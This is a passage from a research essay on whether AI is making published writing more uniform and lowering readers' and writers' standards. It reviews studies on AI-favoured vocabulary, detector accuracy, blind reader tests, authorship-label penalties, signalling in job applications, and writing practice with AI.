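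A short story can lose a few details and still be the same story, but the meaning of an argument for or against self-driving cars can depend on words such as "not" and "perhaps". Several of Sourati and colleagues' prompts also told the model to preserve the meaning. Some of the essay researchers' prompts asked it to expand or complete the essay, and these produced the largest shifts. But asking only for corrections shifted the essays too, so the prompts can't be the whole explanation.

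The two studies differ most in their measures. Sourati and colleagues compared each text with its rewritten version, while the essay researchers compared the model's revision with the student's own. Even a similarity of 0.95 would be a large change if students' own revisions typically scored 0.99. Embeddings also mainly reflect a text's subject, so reversing a conclusion may barely lower the score. As a check, four members of Sourati's team rated the similarity of 20 pairs of Reddit texts at an average of 2.97 out of 3, but none of those texts was a student essay defending a position.

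Both findings can be right, because a model usually keeps a text's subject and most of its content but may change a claim the argument depends on.

Peer reviews provide some evidence that AI changes the content of writing outside the laboratory. The essay study also covered reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. It compared two reviews of each of about 9,000 papers, one that a detector had classed as human and one that it had classed as generated. Because both reviews were of the same paper, differences in topic can't explain the results. The generated reviews gave scores about one point higher on average, and they focused less on a paper's clarity and significance and more on whether others could reproduce its results. However, a language model classified the reviewers' comments, and any reviews that the detector put in the wrong group would distort the comparison.

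### Clues about the writer

People's word choices give some indication of their age, personality and politics. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict such traits from texts by people whose traits were known, then compared the programs' accuracy on the original texts and on AI-rewritten versions. Accuracy was about six percentage points lower on average for the rewritten texts but stayed above chance. It fell most for age, from 0.351 to 0.260 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random guessing would score 0.244. The programs were also more likely to classify writers as older, male and Democratic after rewriting. Those three results came from speeches in the US Congress, so the pattern may not hold for ordinary letters or emails.

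The programs had learned only from the original texts. Programs trained on rewritten texts might have found other clues, so the fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the information had disappeared.

Some of the clues that rewriting weakened were also very faint to begin with. One example in the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is the link between pronouns and extraversion. The correlation fell from 0.064 to 0.055, but it was close to zero even before the rewriting.

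### The spread of AI-favoured words

Many more researchers have counted the words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "underscore", than have measured variance. Counting words is simpler and works in many languages. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) first identified each language's overused words by cutting news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in half, having GPT-4.1 mini finish them, and comparing its endings with the originals. The model used "emphasize" within the first twelve words in 5,180 of 100,000 English endings, compared with 16 of the human ones. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the model's overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

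Juzek then checked how often the 20 words the model most overused in each language appeared in real news. Their frequency rose by an average of 15.1 per cent between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while the frequency of comparison words that people and the model used equally often fell by 4.5 per cent. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, including Persian, where their frequency fell by a third. The mix of news sites in the collection changes from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for this. Some of the words were already slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT.

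These words are more typical of some companies' models than others. Claude Haiku's list closely matched GPT-4.1 mini's, with a correlation of 0.85, but Gemini's correlation was only 0.46. The rise is therefore better evidence of GPT models' influence than of a vocabulary shared by all AI.

People can't paste a chatbot's words into speech, so a rise in those words in conversation suggests that speakers have absorbed its vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation, screened to exclude scripted speech. They compared the frequency of words that ChatGPT uses unusually often with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other series chosen to match the earlier trend. Words such as "delve" and "meticulous" abruptly became more common after ChatGPT's release.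 In an experiment with 496 people, a short conversation with a chatbot led participants to use its words, even after they had done an unrelated task.

This makes it more plausible that people's own writing is moving towards the models' style through imitation, which is how Orwell thought bad habits spread. But more frequent use of a few words is weak evidence that whole texts have become more alike. If every journalist wrote "emphasise" twice a year instead of once, the count would double, but no two articles would be noticeably more similar.

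### Richer vocabulary and greater sameness

Two studies looked for a loss of variety in vocabulary and did not find one. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared about 33,000 online news articles from 2018 with 29,000 from 2024, drawn from 20 English-speaking countries. AI-favoured words rose from 0.230 to 0.347 per cent of the text. One measure of vocabulary variety rose from 214 to 255, while two others changed by about as much as they differed between two halves of the same year's articles.

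Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed the full text of all 14,262 papers they could obtain from CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers, from 1982 to 2026. They found that vocabulary variety rose by 18.9 per cent between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, while the variation in sentence length within papers stayed the same. They argue that this contradicts the claim that language models reduce linguistic diversity.

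Vocabulary variety describes a single text, while Sourati and colleagues measured differences between texts. If every author adopted the same rich vocabulary, each paper's vocabulary would become more varied even as the papers became more alike. Sourati and colleagues found that average complexity rose and variance fell, which fits that pattern.

Kosch and colleagues made one direct comparison between papers, using samples of 25 papers per year to calculate the share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two of them. That share stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 per cent from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42 and 0.45 per cent from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39 per cent in 2026, when AI use was probably at its highest. The rise began with papers submitted in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. There is little sign that AI has standardised phrasing at CHI.

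The publisher's copyright notice distorted an earlier version of this comparison. The notice appeared in most of the sampled papers from 2020 but in few from 2019, which made shared phrasing seem to decline over the last few years.

### Topics, rules and writers

AI use is only one of several things that changed. For example, many more computer science papers are now about language models, and papers on the same topic tend to use the same words. To separate style from topic, Kosch and colleagues trained a program to tell papers from 2021–2023 from those of 2024–2026 using only grammatical words such as "of" and "while". Given one random paper from each period, it would identify the later one about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent when they repeated the test on papers from around 2014. AI-favoured words also became more common in papers that never mentioned language models.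 In 2024, "delve" appeared 0.59 times per 10,000 words in those papers and 0.76 times in the others. A change of topic therefore can't explain the whole shift in style.

Editorial rules may explain more of the change. CHI replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, the year its authors began choosing longer words. Kosch and colleagues found that the later increase in word length was about the same in short and long papers, so longer papers did not cause it. But they could not separate the rule's immediate effect from other changes that year.

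The people who write have changed too. CHI published 746 papers in 2021 and 1,703 in 2026, and many of the added papers probably came from new authors. In biomedical research, according to work that Juzek cites, AI-favoured words spread faster among authors at universities in non-English-speaking countries. If these authors wrote a larger share of papers, the average use of these words could rise without any individual author writing differently. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same writers before and after 2022. Kosch and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't, and the analyses of monthly variance and news vocabulary also compare collections of texts.

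### What detectors miss

Estimates of AI use depend on detectors, and detectors make mistakes. Binoculars catches more than 95 per cent of generated texts in benchmark tests and wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of human ones. Suppose the rates are exactly 95 and 1 per cent. If 2 per cent of a forum's stories are generated, the detector flags about 2.9 per cent of all stories, and a third of those flags are wrong. This would make it unfair to accuse an individual writer on the strength of a flag, but a researcher who knows both error rates can still estimate the total:

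share generated = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The calculation works only if the error rates stay the same, and they may well change. Binoculars is less reliable on texts that people and models wrote together, which may be the most common kind of AI-assisted writing. Detectors have also wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers more often than writing by native speakers, so an increase in non-native authors could look like a rise in AI use. As people pick up chatbots' vocabulary, detectors may wrongly flag more of their own writing.

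Authors can also disguise generated text by having another model rewrite it. Suppose this cuts the detection rate from 95 to 50 per cent. If a fifth of texts are generated, the detector flags 10.8 per cent of all texts, and the formula gives an estimate of about 10 per cent, half the true figure. Measured AI use could therefore level off or fall while actual use rises, which would weaken any test that uses the measured figure to predict changes in style.

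Lists of AI-favoured words go out of date even faster. At CHI, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23. Kosch and colleagues think newer models probably stopped overusing the best-known words, because authors trying to avoid suspicion would have had reason to drop the others too. Of the 17 words they tracked, 11 were at least twice as common in 2024 as before ChatGPT, and only 6 still were in 2026.

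TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* describes a similar fall in a study of 18,989 abstracts by Fırat Mıhcı, a computational linguist. The share of abstracts containing "delve" fell from 2.75 per cent in 2024 to 0.12 per cent in the part of 2026 he had data for. AI-favoured words as a group rose about sevenfold in computational linguistics after late 2022 but barely changed in mathematics. Mıhcı argues that once editors accept disguised AI text as human, developers may train detectors on it as an example of human writing. He founded the company HumanizeMy.ai, so he has a commercial interest in the claim that detectors fail, but the problem he describes would arise no matter who disguised the text.

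## What readers expect and what they accept

Published writing could become more uniform without lowering readers' standards, because readers can dislike it. Chiang's fourth premise requires them to settle for it. Readers could lower their expectations by predicting worse text, by accepting it, or by reading less carefully, such as skimming more or giving up sooner. Researchers have only partly measured these three changes.

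| What would fall | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Readers' predictions | Guesses about who wrote a text and how long it took, at one point in time |
| Readers' standards | Ratings of the same texts with and without an AI label, from new groups of people between 2023 and 2024 |
| Readers' care | Eye movements over AI and human text, at one point in time |

No study appears to have followed the same readers for months or years to see whether regular exposure to AI text changes what they accept. Such a study would also have to account for improvements in the models, because someone who accepts more AI text in 2026 than in 2023 may have the same standards but be reading better text. Researchers could tell whether standards had changed by showing the same texts to a new group of readers each year.

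The closest existing work is about conversation. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found in two experiments that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. Participants made that choice immediately afterwards, so the researchers then ran a month-long experiment with OpenAI in which people talked to an AI every day about randomly assigned kinds of topics. A study of reading could copy this design by giving people articles written by AI or by people every day for a month.

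Repeated exposure can change readers' predictions if they find out when they are wrong. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, participants compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a model. They found the human text easier to read in only about 30 per cent of pairs, yet they tended to assume that a person had written the more readable text. Participants who received feedback partly unlearned this assumption.

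There is little evidence about how carefully people read AI-generated text. The review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes an experiment in which readers' eyes made shorter pauses and longer jumps when reading AI-generated literary passages. That looks like skimming, but the experimenters did not report how well people understood the passages. In another study, viewers spent more time looking at AI-generated Arabic subtitles than at professional ones, so AI text does not always get less attention.

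### Blind tests

The best-known test of whether people like AI text when they don't know its source used poems. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, showed 1,634 people ten poems each, some by a famous poet and some by ChatGPT, and asked which were which. They did slightly worse than chance because they judged ChatGPT's poems to be human-written more often than the poet's own. In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on qualities such as beauty and rhythm. According to Nature Asia, participants who weren't told anything about who wrote the poems preferred the AI ones.

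Porter and Machery suggest that people who don't read much poetry find the simpler AI poems easier to understand, and mistake the difficulty of the human ones for machine nonsense. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the poems themselves in his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). Both could be right, since a poem can be banal and still please people who value clarity.

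Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared trained and untrained readers directly. They asked writers from leading American graduate programmes to imitate one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood, in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same task. The researchers also produced versions of ChatGPT that they had trained further on the complete works of a single author, for 30 of the authors. Then 28 graduates of writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of excerpts without knowing their sources, making 10,920 judgments in all. The paper reports odds ratios, which convert to these shares of comparisons won by the AI text:

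| AI text and question | Readers with writing degrees | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model: which is better written? | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted model: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
| Model trained on the author: which is better written? | 58% | 70% |
| Model trained on the author: which is closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |

The trained readers had a standard that the prompted models failed to meet. Much of their dislike was associated with features that mark text as AI-generated, including clichés. The detector Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 per cent of those from the author-trained models, and the trained readers no longer objected once those features were gone. The text had improved by their own standard, so they had not become more lenient.

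General readers preferred the AI excerpts from the start, though they hardly agreed on which excerpts were good. Their agreement on the quality of the prompted excerpts was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.41 among the trained readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also found that different groups of readers consistently value different features of a story, which helps explain why studies of AI fiction reach conflicting conclusions.

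The human writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment were imitating other authors, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer a model to Atwood, or to those writers working in their own voices. But Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports a newer study, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, in which readers also liked ordinary AI stories more than human ones, particularly when they wrongly believed that a person had written the AI stories.

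These results support Chiang's fear that the public would happily read the novels from Dahl's writing machine. They are weaker evidence that AI has lowered anyone's standards, because a blind test measures readers' tastes only once, and many people may have preferred clear, familiar writing long before 2022.

### What a label changes

Other experiments keep the text the same and change only what readers believe about its source. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) first reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* that disclosing AI use had no meaningful effect on ratings. They changed their conclusion after a much larger series of 16 experiments with about 27,000 people, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Disclosure lowered ratings in these experiments by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

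*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes how researchers tried to remove this penalty. They varied the genre, point of view and emotional tone, and swapped human characters for aliens, animals or robots. They also gave the program a name and a gender, and had participants read about how capable AI was. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. Readers judged a story just as harshly when they believed a person had written it with AI as a tool. They were stricter than Chiang, who accepts that an artist with enough control over a program deserves the credit.

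The change from the 2023 result does not show that readers became stricter as AI text spread. The larger series began in the same month as the first paper, and a few experiments can easily miss a small effect. Todasco and Cesare found no reliable penalty in their small study, but they may have missed one for the same reason. They measured a gap of about 4 per cent, which is close to the 6.2 per cent.

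In the same study, participants who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with an AI label, but the label made no difference among those who felt positive about AI. If the public warms to AI, labels may matter less even if the stories don't improve. That would be a drop in one of readers' standards, and researchers could detect it by repeating the experiment every few years.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. They showed 556 readers pairs of passages and asked which one better matched a named style, such as Cockney or science fiction. Some readers saw no authorship labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw swapped ones.

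| What readers saw | How often they chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% |

Thirteen language models that did the same task favoured passages labelled as human even more strongly. They chose GPT-4's passages 29.8 per cent of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1 per cent when they were swapped. An editor who used a model to screen submissions would therefore not escape the bias.

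### Why readers take back their approval

Readers can like a text and then mark it down when they learn that AI wrote it. They chose Queneau's passages 44.7 per cent of the time without labels but only 38.5 per cent of the time when they believed that GPT-4 had written them. Those passages had no AI faults to notice, which counts against one possible explanation, that the label makes readers look again and notice faults they had missed.

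Readers may also value a text partly for its origin, as the woman in the earlier example valued her grandfather's letter until she learned that a neighbour had forged it. In the larger series, lower authenticity explained the drop in ratings better than effort or emotional depth did. Fiction may be a special case. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one participant did not mind that AI had edited about a tenth of a guide to operating industrial equipment. Some participants thought better of an author when they learned that AI had written none of the text, and the researchers compare this to the premium people pay for handmade goods.

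But concern about who wrote a text can't explain the whole penalty. Raj and colleagues asked some participants to judge the writing on objective qualities such as coherence and logic, and the penalty remained. A story is equally coherent whoever wrote it, so some of the drop is prejudice about the writing itself.

Even so, these readers still had a standard for authorship in 2024, though not a very demanding one. A 6.2 per cent drop lowers a score of 4.7 out of 7 to 4.4, and someone who gives a story 4.4 may well finish it and read another. Readers also have to know the source to apply the standard, and AI text usually comes without a label. In Todasco and Cesare's study, 14 per cent of participants could not correctly identify the stated author, although the researchers had shown them the name just before the story.

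### How a careful letter stops being evidence

Without a label, readers have to guess from the text how much thought went into it. Careful writing was long a reasonable clue because it took time. Economists call such a clue a signal, following a model that Michael Spence published in 1973. A signal works when one kind of person can produce it more easily than another.

Suppose an employer wants to hire someone who is keen on the job, and any applicant would work up to three hours to be believed keen. A careful letter takes an indifferent applicant five hours. It takes a keen applicant two, because she already knows about the company and has thought about the work.

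| | Keen applicant | Indifferent applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being believed | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Cost of a careful letter without AI | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| Gain from writing it | 1 hour | −2 hours |
| Cost with AI | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Gain, if employers still believe letters | 2 hours 55 minutes | 2 hours 55 minutes |

Without AI, only the keen applicant writes a careful letter, so the employer can take it as a sign that she is keen. If AI lets everyone send one and half the applicants are keen, the employer puts the chance that the writer is keen at 50% both before and after reading the letter. The keen applicant saves nearly two hours, but a careful letter no longer sets her apart.

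The signal fails as soon as the indifferent applicant can write the letter in under three hours, so a tool that halved everyone's writing time would be enough. The signal would still work if a tool saved the keen applicant an hour and the indifferent one nothing.

The employer in this example has correctly learned to expect less information from a good letter, so it makes sense for her to read each one less carefully. She hasn't lowered her standards for applicants or even for letters. Two of the three kinds of expectation can therefore fall while standards stay the same.

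### Job applications and scientific papers

Galdin and Silbert (*Making Talk Cheap*, 2025) tested the model on Freelancer.com, a site where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. To measure the signal, they had a language model score each proposal on nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job description. If a worker had copied a proposal from an earlier one, they gave it no credit for tailoring.

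Before ChatGPT, a proposal tailored one standard deviation better than another improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, since workers who wrote better-tailored proposals had spent more time on them and were more likely to complete the job. Once LLMs were in wide use, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish. Among proposals written with the job site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time.

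Galdin and Silbert then used the data from before ChatGPT to simulate a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tended to charge more, and without a way to show their ability they lost work to cheaper rivals. Nobody has observed a change this large in actual hiring.

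Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers on the same site responded after it launched its AI tool for paying members in April 2023. Across more than 5 million letters, the link between tailoring a letter and being contacted by the employer became 52 per cent weaker. It also weakened for letters written without the tool, so people who still wrote their own lost some of the benefit. Employers who had hired recently adjusted most. Employers in general gave more weight to workers' records on the site, whose link with being contacted became 22 per cent stronger. This probably makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

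Cui and colleagues found no change in how many workers employers hired or how many jobs workers completed. This is compatible with the simulation, which predicted only a 1.5 per cent fall in hiring. It predicted a larger effect on which workers got the jobs, and a count of hires doesn't measure that. However, the simulation also predicted that wages would fall by about 5 per cent. Cui and colleagues found no such fall, but they followed the market for only five months after the launch.

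Workers who spent longer editing the tool's draft were more likely to get an offer. One standard deviation more editing time was associated with an increase of 0.29 percentage points in the chance of an offer, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted letters. Perhaps employers could still tell a draft from a letter that somebody had worked on, although workers who edit more may also be better in other ways.

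Scientific papers show a similar loss. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million papers posted online before peer review, and used word patterns in the abstracts to estimate which had involved a language model. They measured the complexity of the prose by sentence and word length. Among papers with no sign of AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

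So complex prose is still informative to an editor who knows which papers involved AI. Among those papers, it probably indicates that the author left most of the writing to the model. For an editor who can't tell the groups apart, the two relationships partly cancel out. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may instead rely on the author's reputation or university, as Freelancer.com's employers relied on work history.

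The study doesn't show that using AI makes a paper worse. Scientists chose whether to use it, and weaker researchers may have been quicker to do so. The method also misses scientists who heavily edit a model's text, and they may be the most careful users. Reviewers who recognised AI prose may have marked papers down for that reason, which would make the result partly another label effect.

### Signs that readers have become stricter

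Some readers have reacted to AI text by demanding more. "Slop" has become the usual insult for careless AI content, and Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2025. Nate's Newsletter applies the word to anyone who asks for a reader's attention without first engaging with the material, rather than to bad prose. It argues that the time spent on a piece doesn't determine whether it is slop, because a good editor can transform a piece with one question. This view is close to the version of Chiang's first premise that held up in the hard cases.

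Publishers have started to act on such complaints. *StoryScope* (2026) reports that Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 after a check attributed about 78 per cent of it to AI. It also reports that this was the first time a commercial publisher had cancelled a published novel over AI allegations.

The Wall Street Journal made the opposite choice that August. It had published an op-ed in which the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticised the Treasury Secretary's interventions in the bond market. People on social media soon pointed out phrases typical of AI and posted results from detectors. Hensher gives "There is a quieter cost, too" as an example of such a phrase in *Stanley Druckenmiller’s AI use signals a bleak future for writing* (2026). Druckenmiller readily confirmed that he had used AI. He said that he writes everything with it, for the same reason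 he uses a calculator for maths, and that he wasn't embarrassed.

*Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reports that Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's opinion pages, defended Druckenmiller's use of AI. Gigot said the question was whether a column reflects "an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it. The Journal did not tell readers about the AI, even after Druckenmiller had. The tech investor Jason Calacanis called the lack of disclosure unforgivable and said an opinion its author can't take the time to write isn't worth publishing. Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg podcast host, replied that prominent people had long signed op-eds written entirely by their staff, with little controversy.

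Weisenthal's point makes the case poor evidence of falling standards. If the Journal already accepted ghostwritten columns, it has not become more lenient about who chooses the words, though it may now accept worse writing. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, said the column was not great writing, and a human ghostwriter might have removed the stock phrases. But nobody has compared the column with earlier ones on the page.

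The dispute also showed that people apply the standard unevenly. *AI writing is A-ok if you're a billionaire* (Dhawan, 2026) argues that the same conduct can end the career of someone less powerful. *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI* (Drezner, 2026) contrasts the reaction to Druckenmiller with the very different reaction to AI use by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann. *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (Peck, 2026) suggests that the episode could mark a cultural shift towards treating AI writing as no big deal. However, some of the Journal's newsroom staff and its union objected to the precedent, according to *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026).

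*AI Slop Is Breaking the Internet* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Max Spero, who runs the AI-detection company Pangram, as saying that good writing used to suggest that somebody had put in effort, but now makes him wonder whether a person spent any time on it. Pangram estimates that AI wrote 29 per cent of X posts of 250 words or more, about 9 per cent of X posts of between 50 and 250 words, and 41 per cent of long posts on LinkedIn. Spero gains from readers' suspicion because he sells detectors, but his description fits what the employers on Freelancer.com did.

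The strict readers in these disputes are mostly journalists, critics and people who argue online. The general readers in the blind tests were much easier to please, and some people now ask chatbots for stories. In *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), more than a third of the chatbot conversations studied involved generating fiction, from original stories to role play. Someone who asks a chatbot for fan fiction may not hold it to the standard she applies to novels she has paid for, so her request doesn't show that her standards for novels have dropped.

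Better detection could let readers be strict without having to spot stock phrases themselves. The blogging platform Substack now lets readers run Pangram on a post. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that general-purpose models given a simple request were about as good as specialised detectors, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could name the company behind a text 98 per cent of the time when it came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. But Pangram missed nearly all the output of Chakrabarty and colleagues' author-trained models, and preparing such a model and generating a novel's worth of text cost a median of $81 per author. Readers who object to text of that quality will have to rely on writers and publishers to tell them where it came from.

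## What writers expect of themselves

Chiang thinks that writers, like readers, now expect less. For writers, this could mean that they put in less effort, settle for worse work, or lose the ability to write well or never gain it. Any of these can happen without the others. A consultant might have a model draft her reports in a tenth of the time, reject half the drafts, and still write superbly when she has to. A student might work hard on every essay with a model's help and never learn to build an argument alone.

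### Do people put in less effort?

People who write with AI type much less, but they don't always spend much less time. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which people practised rewriting cover letters. In one, participants with an AI tool made about a quarter as many keystrokes as those who practised alone, and said they had worked less hard. But they spent 3.73 minutes on the letter, compared with 4.17 for the other group, and 95 per cent of them edited what the tool gave them.

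Outside the laboratory, many people seem to write their own draft before turning to AI. In an analysis of over a million ChatGPT conversations that Lira and colleagues cite, 24 per cent of messages concerned writing, and about two-thirds of those asked the program to change existing text. Newport, in *Is AI Making Us Lazy?*, describes students who discussed their essays with AI instead of having it write them, which seemed slower to him than filling the page. The heavy users who wrote about money and happiness also reported struggling as much as people without AI.

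Less typing doesn't by itself mean a lower standard for the finished letter.

### Do they settle for less?

No survey or long-term study appears to have asked writers what standards they set for their own work and then checked whether those standards changed. The closest is a survey of 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28 that Lira and colleagues ran with the polling company Gallup in October 2025. Of those surveyed, 79 per cent agreed that AI makes people lazier and 62 per cent that it makes people learn less. But the questions were about people in general, so respondents could agree with both and still consider themselves exceptions.

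Satisfaction is a poor measure of what writers expect of themselves, because a writer who is happy with an essay may have written a good one or may be easy to please. This makes it hard to interpret the heavy users' satisfaction with essays that felt less their own. Asking for criticism is a slightly better clue, because a writer who is easily content has less reason to want it. In Lira and colleagues' study, 60 per cent of participants who had practised with AI asked for feedback after their final test, compared with 64 per cent of those who had practised alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group had used the tool only once, though, and a habit of settling for less would presumably take longer to form.

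People can also fall short of a standard they still hold. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), the economist David Deming discusses a course at Brown University that supposedly banned AI. Students averaged 96 per cent on a take-home midterm. After the professor announced that the final would be in person and supervised, many students dropped the class, and the average fell to 49 per cent. The two exams differed in more than supervision, so the gap doesn't measure cheating. Deming suspects that some students knew that using AI was wrong but did it because they expected their classmates to. If he is right, better enforcement would change what those students do without having to change what they believe.

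The economist Johan Fourie warns that a generated draft becomes a starting point the author may never replace, so her standard could slip without her deciding to lower it. With a blank page she has to ask what she wants to say, but with a competent draft she may only ask whether it is good enough to send.

Standards could also rise. Forssell, a Stanford educator, thinks teachers might stop accepting mediocre essays because a chatbot can produce them (Stanford, 2026). The writer Aaron Ross Powell wants talented students to expect more of themselves for the same reason. In *The Answer to Student AI Writing Slop is Authorial Voice* (2025), he argues that models write better than most adults but their default prose is generic, so a young writer can stand out by developing a voice earlier than schools usually encourage. Neither Forssell nor Powell offers evidence that teachers or students have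 responded this way.

### The weight-room argument

Chiang's case about skill starts from a remark he credits to the linguist Emily Bender, that teachers don't assign essays because the world needs more student essays. In his talk at Princeton, he compared a university student to an athlete who doesn't yet know which sport she will play. Strength training will help her whatever it turns out to be, and he called essay writing strength training for the brain. A student who has ChatGPT write the essay has brought a forklift into the weight room. The argument has four premises:

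1. The purpose of a student essay is to train the student.
2. The training works through exertion.
3. The strength carries over to whatever work the student does later.
4. A student who uses ChatGPT avoids the exertion.

The premise about purpose is true of most school essays, but employers and universities also use grades to judge students, so students have a reason to want a finished essay whether or not they learn from it.

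Research in cognitive science supports the claim about exertion. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue that people acquire skills through practice, so handing the practice to AI will almost certainly hold them back. They cite an experiment in which high school students learned a new mathematical concept. Students whose AI tool would solve the practice problems for them did better on those problems than students without AI, but worse on a later test when no one could use it.

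There is much less evidence that skills transfer. Chiang's argument requires essay writing to make someone better at running a hospital or designing a bridge, but most experiments test people on something very close to what they practised. Whether the last premise holds depends on the student. Chiang says that completing assignments teaches students to think only if they do the work themselves. A student who writes an essay and then asks a model for objections has done that work, and the model has only given feedback.

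### The brain study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that people cite most often on how using AI to write affects the writer. It divided 54 people into three groups of 18, who wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no tools. Each person wrote three essays under the same conditions while electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. Signals from different parts of the scalp were most strongly linked in people writing without tools and least strongly linked in those using the model. The people who used the model also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them accurately.

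In the fourth session of the four-month study, 18 participants switched conditions. Those who had been using the model now wrote alone and showed weaker brain connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as under-engagement.

The study's sample is small for so many comparisons. In their comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the design needed about 159 people for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Some results on particular essay topics rest on two to four essays per group. They also point out that a "significant connection" in the paper is one that was stronger in one group than in another, so people in a group with fewer of them didn't necessarily have less active brains. By their reading, the model's users had more such connections in the beta band than the people without tools.

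The fourth session is the weakest part of the study. Participants wrote on topics they had already written about, and none kept their old tool as a comparison, so familiarity with the topic could explain some of the changes. Stanković and colleagues also found that the paper contradicts itself. According to its results section, people who switched to writing alone quoted more accurately than those who switched to the model, but according to its discussion, they quoted less accurately.

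The trouble with quoting is probably real but unsurprising, since people remember their own sentences better than ones they accepted from an AI. Stanković and colleagues doubt that reciting a sentence shows learning, and would have preferred to test whether participants understood their own arguments. They also note that the search-engine group quoted as well as the group without tools, which they think counts against the idea that delegating more always does more harm. Chiang could reply that people who searched still had to write their own sentences.

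Lira and colleagues note that the experiment did not test writing skill without AI. It is therefore better evidence about effort than skill. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that other scientists warned against drawing strong conclusions from the experiment.

### Learning from an example

Lira and colleagues tested writing skill. In each experiment, participants rewrote a bad cover letter, took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more", and then practised in a randomly assigned way. Some used an AI tool that rewrote letters according to the same five principles. Finally, participants had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI, with copying and pasting disabled.

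GPT-4o scored the final letters on how well they followed the principles. Other people also read pairs of letters and said which applicant they would rather interview. The table uses the differences in scores to estimate the chance that a letter by someone who had practised with AI would score higher than one from the comparison group, again assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

| Comparison group | People in the experiment | Chance that the AI-practised letter scores higher | How often readers chose AI-practised letters | How often readers chose the comparison group's letters |
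|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 2,238 | 63% | 54% | 47% |
| Practised alone | 2,238 | 61% | 54% | 50% |
| Revised with search results | 2,997 | 63% | 51% | 47% |
| Revised with a professional editor's feedback | 2,997 | 56% | 51% | 51% |
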